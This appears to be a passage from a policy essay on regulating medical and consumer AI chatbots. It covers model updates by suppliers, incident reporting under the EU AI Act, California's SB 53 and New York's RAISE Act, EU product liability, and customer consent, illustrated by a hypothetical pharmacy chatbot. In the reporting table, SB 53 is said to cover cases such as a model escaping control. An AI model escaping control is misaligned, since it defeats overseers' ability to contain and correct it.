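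But approved bodies don't certify most Class I devices, and the MHRA confirms that the provisions would not apply to that class. TORTUS, whose maker registered it as Class I, could therefore replace its language model without such a plan. Some similar products are supervised even less. HTN reports recent MHRA guidance that certain tools meant only to transcribe or summarise consultations are not medical devices. The Commission wants closer oversight of some self-declared Class I products before use, which would close part of this gap.

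### When the supplier changes the model

A change control plan assumes that the maker decides when to change its product. The pharmacy chain rents its language model, so the model's developer sometimes decides when to change it.

The chain sends its chatbot the same 500 questions every night, and the chatbot normally refers about 40 of them to a pharmacist. Suppose the developer updates the model one night without telling its customers, and the chatbot refers 65. A number this high would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 nights, so the chain asks the developer whether the model has changed, and the developer confirms the update.

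Five hundred questions are too few to show whether the remaining answers have become more dangerous, so the chain can't assume that more referrals make the new version safer. It switches back to the old version if the developer still offers it. Otherwise, the chain sends every question about drug combinations, pregnancy or children to a pharmacist while it tests the new version on 3,000 unseen high-risk questions.

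The new version fails because two of its answers describe ibuprofen as fine for a day or two for customers on blood thinners. An engineer could quickly write an instruction that corrects both answers. But the chain did not plan this repair, so it should test the repair on new questions and ask for a new review. Pharmacists should keep answering the risky questions in the meantime.

It is less clear what should happen if the new version passes. NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation, its tool for hospital discharge summaries, covers changes of the underlying model. It classes a change as major or minor partly by whether the new model belongs to the same family, and blocks it if measures such as the hallucination rate miss their thresholds. But participants in the MHRA's workshop thought switching to a different version of a model would usually fall outside such a plan.

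Caution about new models is justified because a new model can change every answer at once. But developers retire old models, and a maker that has to wait months for a review may be left with no working product. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a new version from the same family under the plan if the maker can run it beside the old one before any customer sees it. If the developer makes this impossible, the maker should need a new review.

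The chain can avoid most of the problem through its contract. It should insist on a fixed version of the model, several months' notice before the developer retires it, and a warning about any change to the filters around it. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. A company that can't get them from any supplier shouldn't use the model for advice about doses.

### Which injuries must companies report?

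If the new version had reached customers and one had suffered a stomach haemorrhage, whether the chain had to report it would have depended on how the law classified the chatbot. Many of the new AI laws deal with much larger disasters.

| Law | Who reports | Does one customer's injury count? | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The maker | Yes, if the harm to health is serious | 15 days, or 10 after a death | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
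| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | It can, if the model led to serious harm | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Only in unusual cases, such as a model escaping control | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Only in similarly unusual cases | 72 hours | January 2027 |

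Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Makers of high-risk systems must also monitor them throughout their life under a written plan. If a system turns out not to meet the rules, its maker must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

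For AI in medical devices, most injuries are reported through the existing system for devices, and the AI Act requires additional reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. Makers will still have to comply with both device law and the AI Act, which Morgan Lewis expects will disappoint some of them. The AI Act also has its own short version of a change control plan. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its maker specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

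California's law concerns "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report certain other events, such as the theft of a model that leads to an injury. Neither category covers a haemorrhage after bad advice about ibuprofen. New York's law is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. A developer could therefore obey both laws without reporting a thousand separate injuries from bad medical advice.

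The imaginary bank's debt assistant falls outside all four rows of the table. If it tells a customer to skip the rent and she loses her home, the bank has no duty under these laws to report it. The assistant doesn't judge anyone's credit, so it probably isn't high-risk. The model's developer might have a duty to report if the harm were serious enough, but the bank would hear about the eviction and the developer probably wouldn't.

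Illinois has done more to require checks on AI companies than to address consumer harm. Its SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers large developers of the most powerful models and requires annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but the company can pass even if those rules don't mention bad medical advice. For the pharmacy chain, a useful audit would rerun some of the tests and compare the chain's list of incidents with the complaints its branches received.

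Publishing incidents would help customers as well as officials. The Commission recommends that anyone be able to look up the safety record of any medical AI device. The record should include how often people use the device, since 40 incidents in four million uses is a much lower rate than five in 10,000. HTN reports that the Commission also wants fines for makers that break the law and a process for reporting declines in performance. Those reports could alert the MHRA before anyone gets hurt.

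### Who pays when the test was wrong?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive makes clear that software is a product, which the 1985 directive left uncertain, and this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet.

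A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. For software, the directive removes this defence if the defect came from an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An update by another company counts as within the maker's control if the maker authorised or agreed to it. If the chain had accepted automatic updates, it would struggle to blame the developer for the Tuesday change. The customer could also sue the developer, as the maker of a defective component.

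Companies can't use contract terms to exclude this liability, so a cap like Doctronic's $200 would not limit such a claim. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it refuses. A judge could therefore see the chain's record of failed test runs.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. The customer with the haemorrhage could claim under it, but the customer who overpaid for painkillers for two years and Els, the applicant whom the Belgian supermarket's software ranked 310th, would have to rely on other laws.

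Product liability law may also not cover bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product merely because its advice was wrong. The new directive likewise excludes information as such. A chatbot's maker might argue that a wrong dose is only information, but the customer can reply with good reason that the software produced the dose and is meant to produce safe answers.

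Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. If a country misses the date, customers there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a taskforce under one of England's most senior judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A British patient therefore has to sue a person or an organisation. The Commission has asked health bodies to work together so that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

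### Should passing a test be a defence?

A company that tested its product openly, under official supervision, may feel that it deserves better treatment in court than one that didn't. A legal defence based on supervised testing would encourage companies to take part. It might also make them more candid, because a company that expects lawyers to read about its product's failures has a reason not to look for any.

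American law already gives some medical devices such a defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during an operation. The Supreme Court held that most claims of this kind fail if the FDA has put the device through its full approval process. One reason it gave was that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped, whereas the FDA weighs both.

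In 1996, the court had refused similar protection for devices that reach the market through the shorter process, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a device is equivalent to an older one. At that time, the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on each device in the full process and about 20 in the shorter one. Supervised tests of AI so far resemble the shorter process at best. The MHRA did not see the data that companies used in the Airlock, and Utah did not set a pass mark for Doctronic.

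Passing a test, even an excellent one, is a poor reason to refuse compensation. After 30,000 clean cases, nearly 200 of the pharmacy chain's customers could still be injured each year, even though the company had done what its regulator asked. If passing the test were a complete defence, none of them would be compensated. The company would also have less reason to keep looking for harm after the test, and more reason to design a test it could easily pass.

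Passing a test is not itself a defence under the new EU directive. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control, though member states may restrict this defence. A clean test would be weak evidence that the defect was undiscoverable if a known method, such as rewording the questions, would have exposed it.

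A passed test should probably count when a court or regulator decides how blameworthy the company was. It could reduce a fine or punitive damages, or help the company answer a claim of negligence, if the company disclosed every run, stayed within its change plan and acted quickly on bad news. The EU's sandbox rules similarly protect companies from some fines but not from claims for damage.

Insurance can make the cost of compensation manageable. If one conversation in a million causes an injury that costs €50,000 to compensate, cover costs about €0.05 per conversation before the insurer's expenses. If the rate is one in 10,000, it costs €5, and the chain should probably reconsider whether to offer the chatbot at all.

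### Are customers still test subjects?

If a company keeps gathering evidence after release, its customers are taking part in something like a trial, usually without having agreed to one. Ending the monitoring would leave them facing the same risks, and nobody would learn from what happened to them.

The objection is strongest when a company uses its customers to find faults that it could have found itself. If a few hundred simulated questions would have exposed the advice about ibuprofen, releasing the chatbot first only saved the chain money. A company can more reasonably learn from customers about harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in any test it could afford, as long as those customers can get the same service from a person and the company can repair the harm or compensate them for it.

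The kind of consent a company needs from customers depends on what it is doing. A clear notice is enough if it only counts errors and complaints, but reading someone's conversations about their health needs separate permission. Companies often give a new version to randomly chosen customers, and they don't need signed consent if only the menu is different. But if the new version gives different advice about medicines, the company should ask first and let people keep the old version. Consent means less when people can't easily refuse, as in a hospital or a job application, so a person should continue to make the decision in those cases.

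The British public seems to take a similar view. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for medical AI, provided it meets strong safety standards, humans oversee it and patients know when it is part of their care. In workshops for a smaller Commission study, 78 members of the public put accuracy first and thought that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

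Customers in the first stage of a release take a risk that makes the product safer for everyone who comes later, so the chain should pay for their injuries without making them prove a defect in court. It should also tell them when something goes wrong. Suppose the chain had missed the Tuesday update and withdrawn the new version only after nine days and about 49,000 conversations. Going back to the old version would not help a customer who was already taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The chain would have to find the people who had asked about that combination and phone them. It therefore needs to keep, for at least a few months, a record of who asked about which medicines and which version answered, even if it deletes the rest of the conversation.
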